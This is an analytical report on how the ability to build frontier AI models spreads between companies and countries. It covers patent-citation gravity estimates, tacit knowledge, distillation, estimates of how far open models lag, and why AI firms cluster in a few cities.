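Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025), in *Owning the Intelligence*, studied more than 400,000 AI patents granted between 2010 and 2023. Applicants in China held 220,463 of them and applicants in the United States 80,371, but the American patents received 47 percent of all citations and the Chinese patents 27 percent.

Inventors also favored patents from home. Of the citations American patents made to patents from the United States, China, Japan, the EU and South Korea, about 80 percent went to other American patents. For China, the domestic share was 73 percent. European patents cited American ones most, with 59 percent of their citations going to American patents and 21 percent to other European ones. That 21 percent is still high for a bloc with so few AI patents, since only about 5 percent of the other four economies' citations went to European patents.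 Some of the difference may come from companies citing their own patents.

To measure the effect of distance, Santarlasci and colleagues estimated a gravity equation with citations in place of trade. They reported four versions:

| What the model accounts for, besides distance, language and similar ties | Distance elasticity | Effect of doubling the distance |
|---|---|---|
| A separate constant for each country | -0.61 | -34% |
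| GDP, income per person and research spending | -0.73 | -40% |
| The same, plus AI patents and technological similarity | -0.08 | -5% |
| The same, plus EU membership | -0.10 | -7% |

In the first version, a common official language raised citations by about 73 percent. In the third version, it still raised them by more than 50 percent, but the effect of distance had nearly vanished and was only weakly significant. Santarlasci and colleagues conclude that distance still matters but technological capability matters more.

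The 34 percent and 5 percent figures come from quite different models, so the drop between them supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to. The first model includes country fixed effects, which are constants that absorb everything about a country that stays the same over the period, including its average capacity to invent and its average number of AI patents. The model therefore already accounts for the United States having far more AI patents than Portugal. The estimated effect of doubling the distance is still a one-third cut in citations, so differences in average capacity can't explain it.

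The later models drop the country constants and use about a third fewer observations. The second and third rows are more comparable, because they use the same observations and neither has country constants. Between these two rows, adding AI patents and technological similarity shrinks the distance effect from -0.73 to -0.08. But neither model properly accounts for how remote each country is from all its partners, the problem that Anderson and van Wincoop identified in trade and that researchers usually address with country constants.

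Technological similarity is harder to dismiss because it describes a pair of countries, so the country constants don't absorb it. Nearby countries may cite each other partly because they work on similar problems. But that similarity could itself result from being close. If German and Dutch engineers work on the same things because they meet often, a model that holds similarity constant removes part of the effect of distance. A model with both country constants and technological similarity would help settle the matter, but Santarlasci and colleagues did not report one.

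Countries with no AI patents also pose a technical problem. The researchers added 0.0001 to each variable so they could take logarithms. On the log scale, the step from no patents to one is then as large as the step from one to 10,000. This may distort the estimates that depend on patent counts, including the smallest distance effects. A further check for country pairs with no citations gave almost the same elasticities, but it kept the same sets of variables and so doesn't resolve these objections.

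Capability largely determines how much a country takes part in the exchange of ideas, while distance and language affect whom it exchanges them with. As expected, a country with twice as many AI patents makes about 73 percent more citations in the third model and, by a similar calculation, receives about 56 percent more. Similarly, the size of an economy predicts its trade very well, but distance still halves the trade between two economies of a given size. For the effect of distance itself, the 34 percent is a better starting point than the 5 percent, though some of it may reflect technological similarity unrelated to location.

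### What patents leave out

Patents are a poor record of modern AI. IBM has the most AI patents, with 9,138, nearly three times as many as Google. The top 20 include State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, and several Chinese universities, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Patent offices usually take years to grant a patent, so data that end in 2023 contain little of what companies invented after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

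A patent's recorded location can also be misleading. Santarlasci and colleagues assigned patents to the applicant's country, which gave the Cayman Islands 1,753 AI patents, more than Israel. They attribute this to the islands' tax advantages. A California patent that cites a Cayman one may really be citing the work of an engineer in Shenzhen or in the next building, and the distance in the gravity equation would then be wrong.

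Most of what developers know about building large models is in research papers, code, model weights and the experience of their staff. Papers and open-weight models are available almost everywhere on the day of release, so patent citations may exaggerate how much distance slows the spread of published ideas. Methods that a company keeps secret produce no citations, and competitors often learn about them only by hiring someone who has used them.

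## How the ability to build advanced models spreads

A company can lock up its files, but its researchers have never written down some of what they know. This is tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by working with someone who already has it. Collins (2001) credits Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, with the idea that scientists rely on it. Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance, and a beginner who had memorized the physics would still fall off.

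How fast the ability to build frontier models spreads depends partly on how much of it can be written down. Written instructions can reach another country in seconds, but skills that people learn from one another spread only as fast as those people can visit or change jobs.

### Learning to build a laser

The classic evidence that papers leave out essential skills comes from physics. In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had reached. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories where the technique originated.

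Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

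Secrecy was part of the reason. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But the builders often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, believed it had to follow them very precisely, and couldn't. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminum banister rail as electrodes.

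Collins thought this field was unusually good for showing tacit knowledge because it was new and experimental, so evidence from a dozen of its laboratories can't show how much tacit knowledge matters in other fields. The need for it also didn't hold back the best groups for long. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser.

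A British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work. AI models don't have this problem when copied, so tacit knowledge matters less for using AI than for building the next model.

### What is hard to write down about training

Even choosing the training data takes judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, gives a sample task in which the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The finished model's score is its average over the nine languages, each counted equally. The collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu pages more than four times, and repetition has drawbacks. Published papers offer rules of thumb,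 but the right choice depends on the data and the size of the model.

Running the cluster takes a different kind of experience. When tens of thousands of chips run for months, some will fail, and a single faulty one can stall the others or corrupt the results. Engineers have to find it quickly and restart from a saved copy. Even when every chip works, the model's error rate sometimes jumps or stops improving, and the cause might be bad data, a rounding problem or a setting that makes each adjustment too large. Someone who has seen the same pattern before may recognize it in an hour, while a newcomer may spend days of expensive computing on wrong guesses.

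Researchers also have to judge which experiments are worth running, since an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that can copy other companies' published methods, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out for themselves what works.

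Some of this knowledge can be written down, such as a list of settings, a recipe for mixing data or a record of failed ideas, and companies protect it by keeping it secret. These secrets can leak in one conversation, while learning to diagnose a failing training run takes months. Outsiders can't tell how much of a leading company's advantage comes from secrets and how much from skill, so it is hard to predict how long the advantage would survive a leak.

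### How developers copy one another

Published papers spread methods and evidence that they work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Papers usually leave out failed attempts and much of the detail about data. They help leaders as well as followers, because large companies read them too. Epoch AI notes that some published ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in larger training runs.

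Competitors can also learn from a product that no paper explains. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Knowing that something is possible may be the most valuable thing a rival learns, because it justifies trying. The inventors of the TEA laser built it despite being told that the principle could not work. Most British scientists first heard of their success from a short note in *New Scientist*, which prompted them to start building their own lasers but didn't explain how to get one working.

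Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use all of its abilities and train it further for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that one such model, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes.

Downloaded weights don't include the skill to build a successor. They usually come without the training data, the records of failed runs or the people who learned from those failures. One British laboratory that failed to build a TEA laser eventually bought one. That gave it a beam for its experiments, but buying a laser doesn't give a lab the skill to design a better one. A country that relies on downloaded models similarly has to wait for someone else's next release.

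It also depends on the developer continuing to release weights. Meta, once the most prominent American advocate of open models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Baidu, another Chinese company, instead opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the cheapest way to copy what a closed model can do. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of distilling its model Claude. About 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

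DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares these models' scores on AIME (a difficult mathematics contest), MATH (easier contest problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
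| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent of R1's score on AIME. Its GPQA score is not far above the 25 percent it would get by guessing. A company that tested its distilled model only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much of the original model's ability it had copied.

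Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute. The developer still has to do some of the work itself, because reasoning models also need large-scale training by trial and error on practice tasks that the developer must build. The owner of the model being distilled can also cut off suspicious customers or keep its best model private. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

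Hiring is the best way to transfer tacit knowledge. Four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved someone spending an extended period at another laboratory. An engineer who has rescued failing training runs at one company can do it at the next, and can teach others. But the new employer doesn't get the old one's computers, internal software or teams, and the engineer's knowledge of the latest methods goes out of date. Researchers also often move to the companies that already lead, so hiring doesn't reliably help followers catch up.

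Epoch AI asks whether each form of copying helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. Only distillation clearly does. If both sides gain equally, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Many followers face a gap of roughly that size. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, although it calls the evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this.

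### Which countries build large models

Despite all this copying, few countries can build large models so far, and only one is at the front. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States.

The list is longer if it includes every model above Our World in Data's low threshold of 10²³ operations. Falcon-40B, a 2023 model from the United Arab Emirates, passed it with about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 275 times as much. International projects can also make the ability look more widespread than it is, because a model with developers in several countries, such as the French and American developers of BLOOM (2022), can count once for each country.

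Adding up training compute instead of counting models avoids both problems. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* does this with Epoch AI's database of notable models, dividing the compute of joint projects equally among the countries involved. As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the compute.

Poleg's calculation leaves out models with no estimate of training compute, including some of the most important. Epoch AI's data include estimates for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 but not for the American models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the calculation probably understates the American share. These omissions don't cast doubt on the two countries' joint dominance, since no third country is known to have trained a model on that scale.

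### How far followers trail the frontier

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Most other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. In 2026 that is nearly the same comparison, because most of the best open models are Chinese, but in earlier years the American company Meta often had the best open model.

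In Epoch AI's main estimate, open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than it. The lag is the time since that date.

The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better". Benchmark scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This threshold favors open models, and the noisier the scores, the shorter the lag appears. When the researchers instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

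The size of the lag depends on how it is defined. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed its level by November. But it came out more than eight months after GPT-5, the model it had overtaken. Both figures are correct, and news reports could call either one "the lag".

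Other researchers have used different tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company.

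| Comparison of open and closed models | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, early 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter test |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | about 7 |
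| Epoch AI, cyberattacks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models on tasks that resemble a public test. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers do more of this training. The gap may also be larger on longer tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

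Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the clearest case of conflicting results. Moonshot presented it as comparable to the best American models, and Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, calls it probably the best open-weight model. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored only 32.2 percent in a joint British and American government test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, had similarly judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the strongest open model at cyber tasks when it was released, but well below the best closed American models. Cyberattacks may be an unusually weak area for these models, so the gap in ordinary office work could be smaller.

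It's also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods, each beginning with an advance by a leading company. Open models took about a year and a half to match the first leading model of the first period, 8.5 months in the second and 4.8 months in the third. This decline is based on only three cases and depends on where the researchers chose to begin each period. If the lag halved again, it would be under two and a half months, less than the three months that Epoch AI suggests for a single training run. The researchers still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

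AISI also found that the gap had narrowed, from between six and ten months for earlier open models to between four and seven. Epoch AI found that it had widened slightly, from an average of three months before late 2025 to four in early 2026. A single release can change these estimates a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest around DeepSeek-R1, a month later.

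All of these figures count from a model's release, but its developer can use it earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Some leading models never become public. The gap between the best models inside companies is therefore probably larger than the public comparison suggests, though one can't simply add those days to the lag, because followers also test their models before release.

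Even a lag of eight to ten months is short for a technology this expensive, so know-how clearly leaks. But leaks can't fully explain how fast followers catch up. Training takes about three months, so a developer that started only after seeing a rival's new model, and caught up in four months, would have had about one month to work out how that model was made. Followers must also be pursuing many of the same ideas alongside the leaders, or using distillation to speed up the last stages of training.

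The lag has also lasted for more than three years, which suggests that leaders make new advances about as fast as followers absorb the old ones. A steady lag matters more when progress is faster. If the pace doubled, followers six months behind would be missing twice as much progress.

### Whether AI will supply the missing skill

AI may soon provide some of the judgment that followers now have to learn from people. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by separating the planning of experiments from the programming. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. Each of the eight research tasks had a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

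Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human, so a result that took the human 23 hours of chip time would take the model about 10. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differed widely between tasks. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled much more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

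This pattern suits followers, who need to reach a known level cheaply more than they need to go beyond it. The models' ideas suit followers too, because much of catching up is combining known methods well. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI system to classify 540 of the models' submissions. Most tuned or combined known methods, and none contained a structural component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything in these short tasks either, so the result doesn't show that people are more original.

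The test leaves out much of what makes frontier training difficult. Nobody had to run a large cluster, and every task came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

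The models didn't have to choose the research problem either, and they may be weak at this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The skill of picking questions is hard to test, because even experts often disagree about which projects are promising. Anthropic built a benchmark from researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals, and it estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

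Suppose, though, that AI does supply the missing skill. A leading company has ten times the compute of a follower, and its researchers get twice as much out of each experiment, so its advantage is twentyfold. If both companies hand their experiments to Opus 5.5, the difference in skill disappears and the advantage falls to tenfold. The follower has partly caught up, but compute matters more than before because it is the only difference left.

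The leader's advantage grows if it keeps its newest model to itself. At the current rate of doubling, a model four months newer is about 2.5 times as efficient, which would turn the tenfold advantage into one of about twenty-five. This rough calculation assumes that results from small tasks on one chip carry over to frontier research. The leader could also use more compute to let its models think longer about each experiment. Opus 5.0 became more efficient as Jaffe and Sherburn allowed it more reasoning.

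Whether AI narrows or widens the gap in research therefore depends largely on how soon followers can use the best models. A developer in a country that the leading companies refuse to serve would have to rely on open models, which are months behind and, at the current pace, several times less efficient at this kind of work.

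## Why AI companies cluster in a few cities

People learn much of the skill needed to build frontier models from their colleagues, and most of the people who have it work in a handful of cities. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and Nvidia are headquartered within about 50 miles. The leading Chinese developers are more spread out. Moonshot, Zhipu AI and Baidu are in Beijing, MiniMax is in Shanghai, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou. The best-known developers elsewhere include Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris.

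Computing research was clustered long before ChatGPT. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, found that the ten largest clusters had 69 percent of American computer science inventors and 77 percent of semiconductor inventors. In a working paper with the same title, Moretti (2019) notes that inventors were more concentrated in 2007 than in 1971, despite the internet and cheap calls. Most large clusters are in expensive cities, so companies presumably get something in return for the cost.

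### What companies gain from being close

In 1890, the economist Alfred Marshall gave the classic explanation of why businesses in the same trade cluster. He named three advantages: a shared pool of workers, shared suppliers and the spread of ideas.

A shared labor pool protects both workers and companies against bad luck. If a startup in San Francisco fails, its engineers can find similar work without moving. If a company's training run goes wrong, it can hire someone nearby who has fixed the same problem. In a city with only one AI company, the engineers would have to leave to find similar work, and the company would have to persuade someone to move there.

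Specialized suppliers need several customers to stay in business. A firm that writes practice tasks for training reasoning models, or a lawyer who knows how to license training data, may find enough clients around San Francisco but not in Denver. For AI, being near such suppliers is probably the weakest of Marshall's three advantages, because developers can buy much of what they need from far away. The most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and an engineer in Denver can rent the same cloud compute as one in San Francisco.

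Knowledge spillovers are the benefits companies get from what their neighbors have learned. Marshall wrote that where a trade is concentrated, its secrets "become no mysteries; but are as it were in the air". An engineer who hears at a party that a rival company gave up on a method after three months can save her own employer those three months.

Venture capital also draws companies together. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, and they often sit on the board, suggest people to hire and decide every year or two whether to invest more. This work is easier when the company is a short drive away, so founders go where the investors are, which gives the investors a reason to stay. Being near investors matters most to a startup without revenue and much less to a company that can raise billions of dollars worldwide.

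### How cheaper delivery can concentrate an industry

Marshall's advantages explain why a cluster holds together, but not why one forms when two places start out alike. Paul Krugman explained this in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* (1991) with the core-periphery model. The model has two regions, farmers who stay where they are, and factory workers who can move. Each factory has a fixed cost, so making everything in one place is cheaper than splitting production, but shipping goods to the other region costs money.

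When delivery is expensive, factories spread out to serve the farmers in both regions. As delivery gets cheaper, serving everyone from one region starts to make sense, and a firm saves the most by choosing the larger market. Its workers spend their wages there, so the market grows and attracts more firms. Goods made nearby also cost less, so wages buy more there, which attracts more workers. A small initial lead can grow until nearly all the factories are in one region.

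*Globalization and the Inequality of Nations* (1995), by Krugman and Anthony Venables, adapts the argument to countries. Workers here can't cross the border, but firms buy inputs from one another, so they save money by being close together. As firms gather in one country, wages there rise. At moderate delivery costs, being near suppliers and customers is worth the higher wages. When delivery becomes very cheap, closeness saves little, and firms move to the low-wage country until wages even out. Falling delivery costs can therefore first concentrate an industry and later disperse it.

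An invented example shows the reversal. A company sells 60 units in a large market and 40 in a small one. Each plant has a fixed cost of 20, and higher wages add 0.05 to the cost of every unit made in the large market. Units need delivery only if they are sold outside the market where they are made. With a single plant in the large market, the company pays 20 for the plant, 5 for the higher wages and 40 times the delivery cost per unit.

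| Delivery cost per unit | Plants in both markets | Only in the large market | Only in the small market | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 43 | 49 | 56 | Both markets |
| 0.40 | 43 | 41 | 44 | Large market |
| 0.10 | 43 | 29 | 26 | Small market |

Sending a model's answer to a user costs almost nothing, so AI's delivery costs are lower than even those in the bottom row. A developer can serve the world from one place and has little reason to move closer to its users. But the bottom row also implies that this place should be cheap, and San Francisco is one of the most expensive cities in the United States.

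AI companies probably cluster because know-how, one of their main inputs, is still hard to move, even though their product is cheap to deliver. Krugman and Venables used the same delivery cost for products and inputs, so their model does not predict dispersal in this case. Clusters should last as long as being near other developers is worth more than the extra rent and wages.

### Whether inventors do better in large clusters

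Moretti produced the best-known estimate of that benefit, using the patents of 109,846 American inventors between 1971 and 2007. He defined a cluster as the inventors in one field and one city in a given year. Productive people may simply prefer large clusters, so he measured how each inventor's productivity changed with the size of her cluster, for example when she moved.

The published elasticity is 0.0676, so a cluster 1 percent larger goes with about 0.07 percent more patents per inventor a year. A cluster twice as large goes with about 5 percent more, and one ten times as large with about 17 percent more (10^0.0676 ≈ 1.17).

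The effect may be stronger in computing. The working paper estimates an elasticity of 0.194 for computer science, which would mean a 56 percent gain from a tenfold larger cluster. The 56 percent is probably too high, because it comes from a model with fewer controls that also gives a higher elasticity for all fields together (0.108). The working paper also estimates that the United States would produce 11 percent fewer patents a year if each field's inventors were spread evenly across cities.

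Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title, found serious errors in the two tests meant to show that large clusters cause the extra patents. One was supposed to rule out that employers in large clusters hire inventors who are about to become more productive anyway. It did not use the changes in cluster size that come from inventors moving, and when Wiebe corrected this, the effect disappeared. The other test used companies' growth in other cities to predict the growth of a local cluster. Moretti had not sorted the data by city, so his program subtracted one city's numbers from another's. With the data in order, the result was no longer statistically significant. The comment appeared in the July 2026 issue of the American Economic Review, which had published the original paper.

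Clusters may still have a real benefit, because Wiebe points out that the data misclassify some moves, which could hide it. But the 17 percent is now a correlation that may or may not be causal. His blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* also reports that, once another error is fixed, the quality of patents, measured by citations, falls as clusters grow. Large clusters may produce more patents partly because large companies file weak ones for use in lawsuits.

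The working paper also has evidence from Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed more than half of all inventors in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed Kodak's film business, and the city's cluster shrank by 49 percent relative to others. The productivity of inventors at other companies, outside photography, fell by about a fifth relative to inventors elsewhere. That implies an elasticity of at least 0.3, more than four times the main estimate. The gap suggests that something besides the smaller cluster was hurting Rochester. Xerox, another large local employer, was also in trouble, and in a simpler comparison that left it out, the drop was only about 7 percent.

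Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, used state income taxes to get around the same problem of cause and effect. If New Jersey raises taxes on high earners, some of its best inventors will move to places like Silicon Valley for reasons unrelated to how inventive those places are becoming. They predicted such moves among 716 local areas from 1977 to 2009. Each additional top inventor who moved to an area raised local inventors' patenting by 6 percent. The gain was 4 percent for inventors who neither worked for the newcomer's employer nor invented anything with the newcomer, which is closer to what Marshall meant by ideas in the air.

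This is better evidence of a causal effect than Moretti's main estimate, but the effect is surprisingly large. In an average area, 6 percent is about five patents a year, which is a lot for one person's influence. Taxes on high earners also affect executives and investors, who could account for some of the gain if they moved to the same places as the inventors.

Local spillovers therefore probably exist, but nobody has reliably estimated their value to an AI company. In addition, all of these studies use patents from before 2010.

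### Meeting in person

For nearby companies to learn from one another, their employees probably have to meet. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, measured such meetings with smartphone location data from Silicon Valley in 2016 and 2017. They identified about 51,500 workers at companies that might file patents and counted a meeting whenever workers from two companies were in the same place at the same time.

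Companies arrange meetings with people they want to learn from, so a correlation between meetings and citations would be weak evidence that meetings lead to citations. Atkin and colleagues therefore looked for meetings that depend on the layout of the area. The headquarters of Apple, Google and Intel, for example, are about equally far apart. If people who work near Apple and Google tend to go out in Palo Alto, and people who work near Intel go out in San Jose, Apple and Google employees will run into each other more often than they run into Intel employees. The researchers measured these patterns using meetings between workers at neighboring companies in unrelated industries.

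A study that used phone locations to identify meetings estimated that a quarter fewer meetings would reduce patent citations between companies in Silicon Valley by about 8 percent. If a quarter of office workers stayed at home permanently, meetings would fall by 17 percent and citations by about 5 percent. The method can't show whether meetings create new citations or only change which companies get them. It may also count strangers in the same café as having met, although this error would tend to make any effect look smaller.

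People may learn from one another only over very short distances. *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* examines a technology hub that assigned office space to 251 startups at random, so similar companies could not choose to sit together. Startups were more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbor already used it. Beyond 20 meters, startups on the same floor had no more influence than those on a different floor. Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence that proximity affects adoption, though adopting a web tool is much easier than learning to train a frontier model.

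Companies can also put their own staff in different cities and connect them by video. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, studied how distance between team members affects their work, using 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications. They called a work disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the sources it built on. As the distance rose from zero to more than 600 kilometers, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28 to 22 percent, and the share of disruptive patents fell from 67 to 55 percent.

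Most of that difference comes from the kinds of teams that work remotely. When Lin and colleagues accounted for field, period, team size, the individual researchers and other factors, the drop was from 20.4 to 19.5 percent for papers and from 58.2 to 56.5 percent for patents. A company would probably accept a drop that small if it could hire a much better researcher by letting her stay in London. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average, so remote work may suit projects that develop a known idea.

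Remote work changed what researchers did on a team much more than it changed the team's results. Among scientists who worked on both local and remote teams, 63 percent helped conceive the research when the team was in one city, compared with 51 percent when it was spread across cities. In remote teams, little-cited researchers were also less likely to develop ideas with highly cited colleagues. A young engineer who joins a distant office may therefore run experiments for years without learning how the senior researchers choose them.

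### How long a birthplace keeps its lead

Even if clusters benefit the people in them, the work may eventually spread. *The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,286 technologies, including machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones. The study used patents to find where each technology began and followed it through 51 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. Of the technologies that companies discussed most with investors, 56 percent came from Silicon Valley or the big cities between Boston and Washington.

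The jobs spread slowly. Kalyani and colleagues measured how unevenly each technology's jobs were distributed across 917 urban areas, relative to all jobs. The unevenness fell by just under 2 percent of its starting level each year. At that rate, the jobs would take about 54 years to become evenly distributed, or 82 years in another version of the calculation. Both figures are extrapolations, because the study had little data on technologies more than 30 years old.

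A technology's birthplace kept its advantage for about 31 years in low-skill jobs and 45 years in high-skill ones. The type of work made an even larger difference. Jobs using a technology spread about two and a half times as fast as jobs researching, developing or producing it, and the birthplace's lead in research, development and production jobs showed no statistically detectable decline. The true difference may be larger, because the method for telling the two kinds of jobs apart was right only about two-thirds of the time.

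As a rough estimate, if commercial AI began in 2012 and follows the average pattern, Silicon Valley would keep an advantage in low-skill AI jobs until about 2043 and in high-skill ones until about 2057. Jobs that use AI could spread much sooner, because anyone with an internet connection can use a new model the day it comes out. This easy access is a weaker reason to expect research jobs to leave Silicon Valley early. The data cover only the United States, where people can move freely between cities, so they are weak evidence of how fast these jobs will spread to other countries.

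### When a local lead becomes a national one

Goldfarb and Trefler (2017), in *AI and International Trade*, argue that a country's lead in AI depends on whether knowledge stays there. They use a simple equation:

q = Q^α × F(L, K)

Here q is a company's output, F(L, K) is what it could make from its own labor and capital, and Q is the output of the whole industry. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much each company benefits from the others.

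Whether learning from other companies concentrates the AI industry in one country depends on whether Q is national or world output. Suppose α is 0.1 and one country's AI industry is ten times as large as another's. If companies learn only from others in their own country, Q is national output, and those in the larger industry produce 26 percent more with the same staff and equipment (10^0.1 ≈ 1.26). They win customers, their industry grows, and the lead widens until their country has the whole market. If companies learn equally from all others worldwide, Q is world output, and location gives no company an advantage.

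Goldfarb and Trefler found evidence both that AI knowledge spreads across the world and that it stays local. AI researchers publish their algorithms, and people carry knowledge across borders, as Robin Li did when he moved to China to found Baidu in 2000. Irwin and Klenow studied memory chips in the 1980s and found that companies' gains from one another's experience were entirely international. But AI experts still gathered in a few places. Goldfarb and Trefler also cite a study by Azoulay and colleagues as a sign that spillovers are local. It showed that the collaborators of star scientists produced less after the star died. Moretti, however, lists the same study among those that did not find positive spillovers, so it is weak support for either side.

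AI probably falls somewhere between spreading across the world and staying concentrated where it already clusters. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier but have not caught up, although having less compute may be part of the reason.

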